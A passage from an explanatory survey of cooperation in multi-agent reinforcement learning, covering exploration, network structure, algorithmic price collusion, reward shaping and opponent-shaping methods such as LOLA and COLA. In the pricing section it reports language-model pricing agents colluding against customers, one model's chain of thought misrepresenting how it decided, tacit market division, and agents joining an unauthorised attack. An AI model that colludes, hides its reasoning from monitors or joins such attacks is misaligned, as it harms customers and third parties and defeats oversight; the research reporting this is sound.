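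Some apparent cooperation occurs because the agents have learned too little. Geng and colleagues analysed two Q-learners with no memory and identical starting estimates, each of which earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. While both cooperate, occasional exploratory defections earn 4 and eventually raise the estimate for defecting above the one for cooperating. Both agents then defect and earn 1 per round. Because they now update the estimate for defecting constantly, it soon falls back below the estimate for cooperating.

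In the shared game, this cycle can persist as long as agents explore in fewer than about 42% of rounds. At 10% exploration, the paper's formula implies that cooperation looks like the better action about 97% of the time. The agents benefit from cooperating only because neither has learned that it could earn more by defecting.

Exploration can also disrupt cooperation after learners have established it. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes simple Q-learners that reached joint cooperation, soon fell into disorganised play, and then defected for a long time. More exploration helped them stop defecting but made cooperation harder to sustain.

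The damage can be severe when many agents share a policy. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. One neural network chose every agent's actions and learned from their pooled experience. The researchers varied how much the agents explored during training, then switched off learning and measured how often the agents cooperated.

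Cooperation declined steadily as exploration increased, and sooner when the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. The network still settled on stable estimates, but the gap between its estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. Weng and Lee attribute this to the pooling. The same local pattern, such as four cooperating neighbours, can reflect established cooperation at one stage of training and random exploration at another, and the network couldn't distinguish the two. When they added the current level of exploration and the progress of training to what each agent observed, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased.

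Their other remedy is less convincing. Splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, stopped cooperation from declining at high levels of exploration, but these agents cooperated much less to begin with. The experiment also does not establish whether cooperation was ever an equilibrium at the payoffs where it collapsed. It shows that the low-cooperation result was stable and that agents cooperated far more at the same payoffs if they had explored less.

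Exploration doesn't always harm cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies games in which the players' behaviour changes the environment. A designer therefore can't assume that more exploration, or less, will help without knowing the game and how the agents learn.

### Who meets whom

Whether independent learners cooperate also depends on which agents interact. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, gave each of 32 agents its own neural network and a fixed set of neighbours. Mutual defection was more common when agents had more neighbours and when they were fewer steps apart on average. In one family of networks, mutual defection never exceeded 60% of interactions when the average distance was above 3 steps, but often exceeded 80% when it was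 below 2.5.

Weng and Lee's results partly agree. In their small-world network, where a few long-range links connect distant neighbourhoods, cooperation stayed low at every level of exploration. They write in their abstract that random networks eliminate cooperation, but in their main comparison a random network with four neighbours per agent performed almost exactly like the grid.

Group size has a similar effect. Geng and colleagues studied a public good that deteriorates when members defect and recovers only when all of them cooperate. In one example, the good multiplies contributions by 2.8 when it is healthy and by 1.2 when it is degraded. With these values, full cooperation among very patient agents is stable in groups of up to four. In a larger group, each agent has too little influence on the outcome to make its own contribution worthwhile.

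Information about co-players can increase or reduce cooperation. Reputation can sustain cooperation without repeated meetings. Geng and colleagues found that, under a norm that counts every act of cooperation as good, cooperating only with agents in good standing is stable in the shared game if $gq > 1/3$, where $q$ is now the chance of seeing a co-player's reputation. Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners and found that revealing identities could reduce cooperation, because defectors used identities to find agents that always cooperated and to avoid those that retaliated. When agents could see identities and only one past action, less than 30% of interactions were mutually cooperative. When they could see five or ten past actions, the reduction in cooperation was no longer statistically detectable.

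### Pricing algorithms

Researchers in all these studies hope that the agents will cooperate, but cooperation is a problem when agents set prices for competing firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms selling similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period, both firms simultaneously chose from 15 prices. A lower price attracted more customers, but some still bought the more expensive product and others bought nothing.

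If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist owning both would charge about 1.93. With only these two prices, the profits per period work out as follows, with the firm's own profit first:

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.93** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Firm charges 1.47** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

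This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperating.

Each firm used its own Q-learning algorithm, which based its choice on both firms' prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices per firm, there were 225 combinations of previous prices, so each algorithm had 3,375 estimates to learn. The algorithms chose at random at first and explored less over time. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete once neither algorithm's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. At a typical setting, learning took 850,000 periods, or 97 years if firms changed their prices every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

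To measure the result, the researchers compared the average profit per firm, $\bar\pi$, with the profits at the one-shot equilibrium, $\pi^N$, and under monopoly, $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

A $\Delta$ of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, $\Delta$ ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9. At $\Delta = 0.85$, each firm earns 0.32 per period. Profits fell with more competitors, but substantial collusion remained with three or four firms.

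Researchers tested how an algorithm responds to defection by forcing its rival to cut its price for a single period. The algorithm cut its own price in response, and both prices then rose back to their earlier level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) replicated the test with 1,024 pairs of algorithms. The responding algorithm cut its price by 0.30 on average, and the pair took about five periods to recover. The firm that cut its price first gained 0.035 immediately but lost 0.208 afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

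### Strategy or too little exploration?

Calvano and colleagues interpreted this response as punishment that deters price cuts. Many economists count high prices as collusion only if such a mechanism sustains them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts a 2023 objection by Abada and Lambin that the high prices came from imperfect exploration. On their view, the algorithms kept prices high because they hadn't learned that undercutting was profitable, not because the threat of retaliation deterred them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study that found no collusion once Q-learners explored enough.

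In the 2020 experiment, algorithms without memory, which can't punish, earned only slightly more than the coarse grid of prices would explain. Making the algorithms less patient also reduced profits, down to a $\Delta$ of 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues separated "genuine" collusion, which rests on reward and punishment, from "spurious" collusion, in which algorithms fail to find a profitable price cut. They classed their own 2020 result as genuine because of how the algorithms responded to price cuts and how patience affected profits.

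Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then tested the punishment explanation directly. They froze the trained policies and examined them in several ways:

- They forced one firm to raise its price instead of cutting it. The rival still cut its own price in 94% of pairs, even though the first firm had moved towards the monopoly price.
- They traced each pair's path from all 225 situations. In 89% of pairs, every path led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.
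- They matched algorithms with strangers from other training runs. An index of price, on which 0 is the one-shot equilibrium and 1 is monopoly, fell from 0.67 to 0.13.
- They had each algorithm face a hand-written rival that charged a high price until undercut and then priced competitively forever. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms undercut it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable response to each frozen rival, allowing for the rival's reactions over time. This response raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The result seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found both algorithms playing best responses in about half of their sessions and very little room to exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the earlier calculation covering, as they read it, a single price change, while theirs covers a whole plan of changes.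 Differences in training may also contribute, since the gain fell to 10.4% when they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule.

The objection about exploration therefore looks largely right for this experiment. Retaliation makes a one-period price cut unprofitable, but there are more profitable plans that the algorithms never try. The high prices are easy to reproduce with 15 possible prices, but with 200, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

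Collusion can persist even when firms are free to choose algorithms that explore more. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) models two players that each choose how much their own Q-learner explores. In every equilibrium, both earned more than in the competitive outcome. Pairing the algorithms with new rivals may reduce collusion only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues did this and let the algorithms keep learning, $\Delta$ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

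Q-learning may also be a poor guide to the pricing software that firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing. Bertrand and colleagues cite field evidence on pricing software more generally, from a study of German petrol stations in which adopting the software raised profit margins only if several competitors had adopted it too.

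### Cooperation at other people's expense

Language models can also keep prices high, and they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice in the market. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models as pricing agents in markets with two or three firms. They compared each model's behaviour with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The most collusive model accurately stated its cooperative intent but misrepresented how it reached its decisions. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still charged more than the competitive price. Lee and Park conclude that reading the chain of thought is not a sufficient safeguard.

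Firms can collude by dividing up markets as well as by keeping prices high. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided up the markets for several products, each specialising in some of them, without communicating directly.

For the agents, collusion has the same structure as any other solution to a prisoner's dilemma. Bertrand and colleagues observe that economists consider such behaviour harmful, while reinforcement learning researchers consider it desirable. Both can be right because they are usually thinking of different people. In Cleanup, where agents tend a river so that apples will grow, everyone affected is a player. The pricing game also affects customers, who make no moves and receive no reward, so the players' returns don't reflect how the customers are affected.

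In Calvano and colleagues' market, the two firms' combined profit rises by 0.23 per period when both move from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Customers pay 31% more, buy 23% less, and lose 0.39 in consumer surplus. The change is a Pareto improvement for the two firms but a net loss overall, because customers lose more than the firms gain.

Whether agents collude in the economists' sense is a separate question from whether they harm outsiders. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's algorithms may have no working system of punishment, but customers still overpay. Agents can also cause harm outside markets. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had joined in an unauthorised attack. A high total return is evidence that the agents have learned to work together, but whether this is desirable also depends on how it affects everyone else.

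## Changing the rewards that agents learn from

An independent learner defects in the prisoner's dilemma because its update rule contains no term for what happens to its co-player. The most direct remedy is to add one. Suppose each agent in the shared game learns from its own reward plus a fraction $w$ of its co-player's. The agent then maximises

$$(1 + 3q - p) + w(1 + 3p - q)$$

The slope in $p$ is $3w - 1$, so the agent learns to cooperate when $w$ exceeds 1/3, even if the co-player's reward counts for much less than its own.

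The same idea produces unequal results in larger worlds. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents on their own reward plus a share of everyone else's. The groups earned more in both Cleanup and Harvest, but in Cleanup, at least one agent earned nothing in every solution with a total reward above 20. Rewarding the whole group also creates the lazy agent problem, in which an agent that does nothing still receives credit for the others' work.

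### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues tried a different addition, which penalises an agent when rewards are unequal. They took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of $N$ agents with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, agent $i$ learns from

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The $\alpha$ term applies when others earn more than the agent, and the $\beta$ term when they earn less. The usual nicknames are envy and guilt, though both refer only to this arithmetic. Suppose three agents have earned 6, 3 and 0. With the weights that worked best in the experiments, $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the formula gives:

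| Agent | Own reward | Envy penalty | Guilt penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 0.225 | 5.775 |
| **B** | 3 | 7.5 | 0.075 | −4.575 |
| **C** | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | −22.5 |

Envy gives C a reason to punish A. If C fines A, C loses 1 and A loses 50, so the rewards of A, B and C become −44, 3 and −1. C's envy penalty falls to 10 because only B is still ahead of it. With the envy term alone, C's result rises from −22.5 to −11, even though the fine reduces C's own reward.

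A guilt weight of 0.05 can matter in a simulated world, even though it would be too small in the shared prisoner's dilemma. There, defecting on a cooperator would give $4 - 4\beta$ and cooperating would give 3, so $\beta$ would have to exceed 1/4 to make cooperating the better choice. In a simulated world, agents earn rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals. Each total shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step and grows by whatever the agent has just earned, so one apple affects the comparison for many steps. If totals shrank by 5% per step, an apple's contributions to the total would sum to 20 over time, and an agent that stayed ahead of everyone else would lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 through guilt, as much as it earned from the apple.

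In Cleanup, guilt helped but envy didn't. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning lets an agent that is ahead close the gap quickly, because it grows apples for the others. Envy encourages fines, which make free-riding less profitable but don't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt. How much an agent should hold back depends on which apples remain nearby. This changes constantly, so guilt is a noisy signal of how much to take. Envious agents can fine others just as they take too much, so even a single envious agent could protect the whole group's harvest.

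Both terms seem to work by making distant consequences affect rewards sooner. When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared, and envy in Harvest also depended on good timing. Guilt works only if most of the group has it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

### Altruism combined with fairness

Neither penalty gives an agent credit for a co-player's gains as such. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put altruism and fairness into a single formula, and applied it to future returns instead of past rewards. With returns $R_1$ and $R_2$, the first of two agents maximises

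$$\left(a R_1^{\rho} + (1-a) R_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $a$ is the weight on the agent's own return. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is a weighted average, and lower values of $\rho$ penalise inequality more. With the settings for Cleanup, $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, a total return of 10 split evenly is worth 5 to the agent. The same total is worth 1.7 to the agent if the co-player gets all of it, and 0.02 if the agent does.

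Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. With the combined formula, both agents became regular cleaners in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 with inequity aversion. When agents learned from the average of their two rewards, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. These pairs cleaned almost as much in total as pairs using the combined formula, but together they earned 0.18 per step, compared with 0.31.

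In Harvest, the combined formula earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for average reward. Altruism had the most effect there, since changing $\rho$ made little difference except at an extreme value. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each game and compared the methods only on pairs.

### Rewarding influence

Each of these additions requires an agent to see what its co-players earn. Jaques and colleagues proposed one that depends only on what co-players do. It gives an agent extra reward for changing its co-players' behaviour, whatever the change is.

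To measure its influence, agent $i$ considers the actions it could have taken instead. It compares the co-player's likely move, given what agent $i$ actually did, with an average over those alternatives:

$$D_{KL}\left[\,P(a_j \mid a_i, s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{a'} P(a_j \mid a', s)\,P(a' \mid s)\right]$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose an agent is equally likely to move or stand still, and its co-player heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if the agent moves and 0.1 if it doesn't. Averaged over the agent's two actions, that probability is 0.5. If the agent moves, its influence reward is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. If the co-player ignored the agent, the reward would be 0.

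In one Cleanup group, a single agent had the influence reward. It learned to move only when going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether apples had grown outside their view. Groups with the influence reward collected more than ordinary learners in both worlds. They also beat the earlier scores of the inequity-averse agents.

The first version gave agents access to one another's policies. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' behavior from their observed actions, and the method still worked. For Harvest, Jaques and colleagues excluded runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer competitor inflates the group's total.

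The researchers acknowledge that the formula doesn't favour helpful influence over harmful influence. An agent would also be rewarded for frightening a rival away from the orchard. They argue that messages are safer, since a co-player can ignore any message that doesn't help it earn more. When they added a message channel, the agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, these agents met repeatedly, so a misleading sender would have lost its influence.

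### Paying a co-player to cooperate

An agent's co-player can also change the reward that the agent learns from. If the co-player in the shared prisoner's dilemma pays the agent $x$ for each act of cooperation, the slope of the agent's reward in $p$, its probability of cooperating, rises from −1 to $x - 1$. The agent therefore learns to cooperate if $x$ is above 1, and the co-player still benefits if $x$ is below 3, since it gains 3 from each act of cooperation.

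Ordinary trial and error rarely finds such a payment, because the payer benefits only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second neural network that sets payments to the others. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another according to their actions.
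2. Each agent updates its policy on its total reward, payments included.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment network to raise its own return from the environment in the second episode, minus the cost of the payments.

In the last step, the agent works out how its payments changed each recipient's policy, and how that change affected its own return. With payment parameters $\eta_i$ and recipients' policy parameters $\theta_j$, the gradient is

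$$\sum_{j \neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta_i}\theta_j\right)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_j}J_i$$

Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents reach mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma without memory. They also tested the method in a game called Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever, which reduces that agent's own reward by 1. Pairs of ordinary learners ended with a negative total, while pairs using the method came close to the maximum of 9. Agents that could choose a "give reward" action succeeded only sometimes. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the first for cleaning. Together they earned almost as much as agents under central control.

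Agents can also use payments to exploit others. When the researchers paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the payer defected while paying its co-player to cooperate. With the shared payoffs and a payment of 1.5, the payer would net 2.5 and the co-player 1.5. Both would do better than under mutual defection, but their total would be 4 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. The method also assumes that payments are enforceable and that recipients can't refuse them.

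### When the scale of rewards changes

If every payoff in the shared game becomes ten times larger, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 10, and an incentive of 1.5 no longer makes up for it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol called DRIVE that sets incentives from the differences between agents' rewards. An agent whose latest outcome is at least as good as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest reply it has sent.

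Suppose one agent keeps defecting on a cooperator. The defector reports 4, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with −4. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 4. An agent now gets 3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 0 for defecting, while against a defector it gets 4 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases, and it remains better if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten.

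The researchers ran each method 20 times in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a 12-agent Harvest. With DRIVE, agents kept cooperating while rewards grew steadily, decayed or jumped. When rewards oscillated, cooperation dipped as rewards approached zero and then recovered. MATE, a protocol with fixed payments, did about as well while rewards were stable but deteriorated in almost every test where they changed. Yang and colleagues' payment networks worked under all the changes only in the four-agent coin game.

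The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative. Inequity aversion's penalties grow with the rewards, so reward scale shouldn't be the problem. Altmann and colleagues used the weights from the 2018 experiments, and in their prisoner's dilemma a guilt weight of 0.05 leaves defection profitable at any scale.

### Inferring what a co-player wants

DRIVE relies on agents to report their rewards truthfully. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid this by having the agent estimate its co-player's interests from its own. They leave the reward alone and change the agent's estimate of what an action is worth. The agent learns a value $Q(a, b)$ for its own action $a$ and the co-player's action $b$, and a model that predicts the co-player's response to each action. It then scores an action by

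$$Q(a, b) + w\,Q(b, a)$$

The second term is the value the outcome would have for the agent in the co-player's position. In a single round of the shared game with $w = 1$, if the agent predicts that the co-player will cooperate, cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4. If it predicts defection, cooperating scores 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting scores 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases. Cooperation again requires $w$ to exceed 1/3.

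The two agents need the same available actions and broadly similar incentives, but their payoffs can differ. Pairs using the method reached the highest possible combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, even when the researchers changed one agent's payoffs.

An agent that cooperated unconditionally with an ordinary learner averaged only 0.7 per round, while the learner averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second, hostile policy by changing the plus sign to a minus. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how far the co-player's actions fall short of cooperation. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps. The ordinary learner learned to cooperate with this agent, and the pair earned 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of ordinary learners.

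Switching helped less in a small version of Cleanup. An ordinary learner and a switching agent earned a combined reward of 16, compared with 18 when the learner's partner always cooperated and 14 for two ordinary learners. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs. The method so far handles only two agents, where it is obvious who defected.

### Reputation

Reputation can tell agents in a large group whom to cooperate with, and it doesn't require any change to their rewards. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 500 Q-learners that met random partners for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw its own reputation and its partner's. A social norm, which is a rule for judging actions, determined how reputations changed:

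| Norm | Actions that earn a bad reputation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | any defection | defection |
| **Simple standing** | defecting on an agent in good standing | cooperation |
| **Stern judging** | defecting on an agent in good standing, or cooperating with one in bad standing | cooperation |

Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a defector damages its own reputation, whereas the other two norms treat the refusal as justified. In both successful cases, cooperation spread quickly once enough agents discriminated by reputation, and stern judging needed fewer such agents.

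The failure of image scoring doesn't necessarily contradict Geng and colleagues' finding that cooperation can be stable under it, because a stable policy can still be hard to reach. Chiva Gil found that the choice of learning algorithm made a large difference. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Q-learners with public reputations didn't start cooperating unless the researchers added a bonus or agents with fixed strategies. Chiva Gil's simulation assumes that a central authority assigns everyone's reputation, whereas agents that relied on gossip would have to deal with errors and lies.

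### Why a principal might refuse

The methods differ in what an agent has to know, which matters most when its co-players belong to someone else:

| Method | Information about co-players |
|---|---|
| **Inequity aversion, altruism with fairness** | their rewards |
| **Social influence** | their actions, once the agent can predict them |
| **Payment networks** | their observations, actions and rewards, and the fact that they learn by reinforcement |
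| **DRIVE** | truthful reports based on their rewards |
| **Reciprocal Q-Augmentation** | their actions, and incentives similar to the agent's own |
| **Reputation** | reputations that someone has assigned from their actions |

Even with all this information, a principal may not want an altruistic agent. The argument runs as follows:

1. A principal wants its agent to earn as much as possible from the environment, not counting any added terms.
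2. An altruistic reward makes the agent give up some of those earnings to help co-players.
3. Selfish co-players can take the help and give nothing back.
4. A principal can't control which rewards the other principals install.
5. Each principal therefore does better by installing a selfish agent, whatever the others do.

Two principals who must each choose between an unconditional altruist and a selfish agent for the shared game face its original payoff table, so the prisoner's dilemma is now between the principals instead of the agents. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that self-interested parties may not adopt a reward based on the whole group's results.

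The third premise has good experimental support, including the guilty agents in Cleanup and the cooperator that earned 0.7 against 3.7. The first is more doubtful, since some principals care about other people or want a reputation for fair dealing. The second doesn't apply to payment networks, because an agent trains its network to increase its own return, so even a selfish principal could install one.

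Conditional altruism addresses the third premise. If a switching agent teaches its co-player to cooperate, its principal earns about 3 per round instead of 1. The principal loses little if the co-player never learns, since an agent that cooperates in one round out of ten against a permanent defector still averages 0.9 instead of 1. This argument applies when agents meet repeatedly or have reputations, can tell who defected, and have co-players that adapt, but conditional altruism doesn't protect an agent in a single anonymous encounter.

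The fourth premise fails if one designer controls all the agents, as the operator of a robot warehouse might. No outsider can exploit the robots, and the operator doesn't mind if one robot gets less reward so that another can get more. Unconditional altruism is then safe. The choice of formula still matters, though, as the gap between 0.31 and 0.18 in Wei and colleagues' Cleanup experiment suggests.

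When the principals are separate, a marketplace or regulator could require all of them to install the same altruistic reward. In the example, each principal would then get 3 instead of 1. The rule would work only if someone could check compliance, and outsiders can't easily tell which reward an agent learned from. DRIVE has the same weakness. According to Altmann and colleagues' analysis of the two-player game, a defector that never reports its reward escapes the penalty and keeps the full 4. An authority could more easily monitor payments and public actions than the rewards inside a company's training runs.

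## Learning that anticipates how the other agent will learn

A principal that refuses to give its agent an altruistic reward may still want it to cooperate when cooperation increases the agent's return. Opponent shaping is one way to build such an agent. The agent still pursues its own return, but it chooses its behaviour partly to influence what its co-player learns. Yang and colleagues' payment networks exert this influence through payments. Other methods use the agent's ordinary actions, so nobody has to enforce a payment.

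### How LOLA changes the update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first of these methods, known as LOLA. Let $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be the expected returns of two agents whose policies have parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. An independent learner takes a step of size $\delta$ along its own gradient and treats $\theta_2$ as fixed:

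$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

LOLA replaces this update in four steps.

1. Agent 1 predicts agent 2's next update. It assumes that agent 2 is an independent learner with learning rate $\eta$, also called the look-ahead rate:

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

2. Agent 1 aims for a high return after that update, $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, instead of a high return now.
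3. If the predicted update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation:

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^T\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

4. Agent 1 differentiates this with respect to its own parameters, remembering that $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\left[\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^T\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\right]$$

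The new term is a product of two effects. The second derivative of $V_2$ measures how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy. (Strictly, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ also depends on $\theta_1$, which would add another term. Foerster and colleagues deliberately left it out.)

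### One update worked through

Suppose that in the shared prisoner's dilemma agent 1 cooperates with probability $a$ after its co-player cooperated and $b$ after its co-player defected. Agent 2 has no memory and cooperates with probability $q$. In the long run agent 1 cooperates with probability $p = aq + b(1-q)$, and the average payoffs are

$$V_1 = 1 + 3q - p, \qquad V_2 = 1 + 3p - q$$

If all three probabilities start at 0.5, an independent learner in agent 1's place would compute a gradient of $-q = -0.5$ for $a$ and $-(1-q) = -0.5$ for $b$, so it would cooperate less in both situations.

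A LOLA agent also considers agent 2's gradient, which is $3(a-b) - 1$. This gradient rises by 3 per unit of $a$ and falls by 3 per unit of $b$. Agent 1 gains $3 - (a-b)$ per unit of $q$, which is 3 here because $a$ and $b$ are still equal. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the extra term is therefore $0.1 \times 3 \times 3 = 0.9$ for $a$ and −0.9 for $b$.

| | Independent gradient | Extra term | Sum |
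|---|---|---|---|
| **$a$ (after cooperation)** | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| **$b$ (after defection)** | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

Agent 1 now rewards cooperation more and forgives defection less, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. With a step size of 0.1, $a$ rises to 0.54 and $b$ falls to 0.36. Agent 2 still loses by cooperating, because its gradient is positive only when $a - b$ exceeds 1/3. A second update raises the difference to 0.37, and from then on agent 2 learns to cooperate more. Agent 1's reward never includes agent 2's payoff.

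### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues tested the method in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs: −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. Each agent remembered one round, so its policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the opening move and four for the possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. By the paper's measure, the LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, and the independent learners did so 21% of the time. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, the LOLA pairs did slightly worse, averaging −1.17.

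The researchers also tested LOLA on matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one agent wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Independent learners drifted into predictable play that a co-player could exploit, while LOLA agents played the equilibrium in about 99% of cases. One interpretation is that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting a co-player's bias would increase its immediate reward but make its own play predictable, which the co-player could exploit after its next update.

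In a round-robin tournament against earlier learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. Direct pairings suggested that a selfish principal should prefer LOLA to independent learning. Switching to LOLA raised an agent's average return from −1.99 to −1.28 against an independent learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. Going one level further and anticipating LOLA updates brought no additional gain, with an average return of −1.17 against a LOLA agent.

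The last test was the Coin Game, a small grid world that has since become the standard next step after the prisoner's dilemma. A red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both take every coin they can, each agent's expected total is 0. Independent learners took coins of either colour in this way, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. LOLA normally reads the co-player's parameters directly. When each agent instead had to infer its co-player's policy from observed moves, the share fell to about 60%.

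### When both agents try to shape

LOLA's prediction is wrong whenever its co-player is not an independent learner, and that includes another LOLA agent. When two LOLA agents play each other, each predicts that the other will be the one to adapt. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, using a version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver a reward of −100. Two LOLA agents averaged −86 because each kept driving straight, which would have taught an independent learner to swerve.

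One could let agent 1 assume that agent 2 uses LOLA, then let agent 2 assume that agent 1 assumes this, and so on. Each level requires higher derivatives, and the sequence may never settle. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, looked for the end point directly. They trained two neural networks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, to output the agents' updates, and penalised them for failing to satisfy

$$f_1 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1 + f_1, \theta_2)$$

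where $\alpha$ is the look-ahead rate. If both equations hold, each agent correctly predicts the other's update.

COLA converged at look-ahead rates where LOLA diverged. In a one-round bargaining game, a proposer could split $10 evenly or keep $8, and the other player could reject an unfair offer, leaving both with nothing. At a high look-ahead rate, only COLA consistently reached the even split. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat at a high rate and earned close to the best possible total. At a low rate, all the methods, including COLA, defected. COLA's networks satisfied the equations much less accurately in the prisoner's dilemma than in simpler games.

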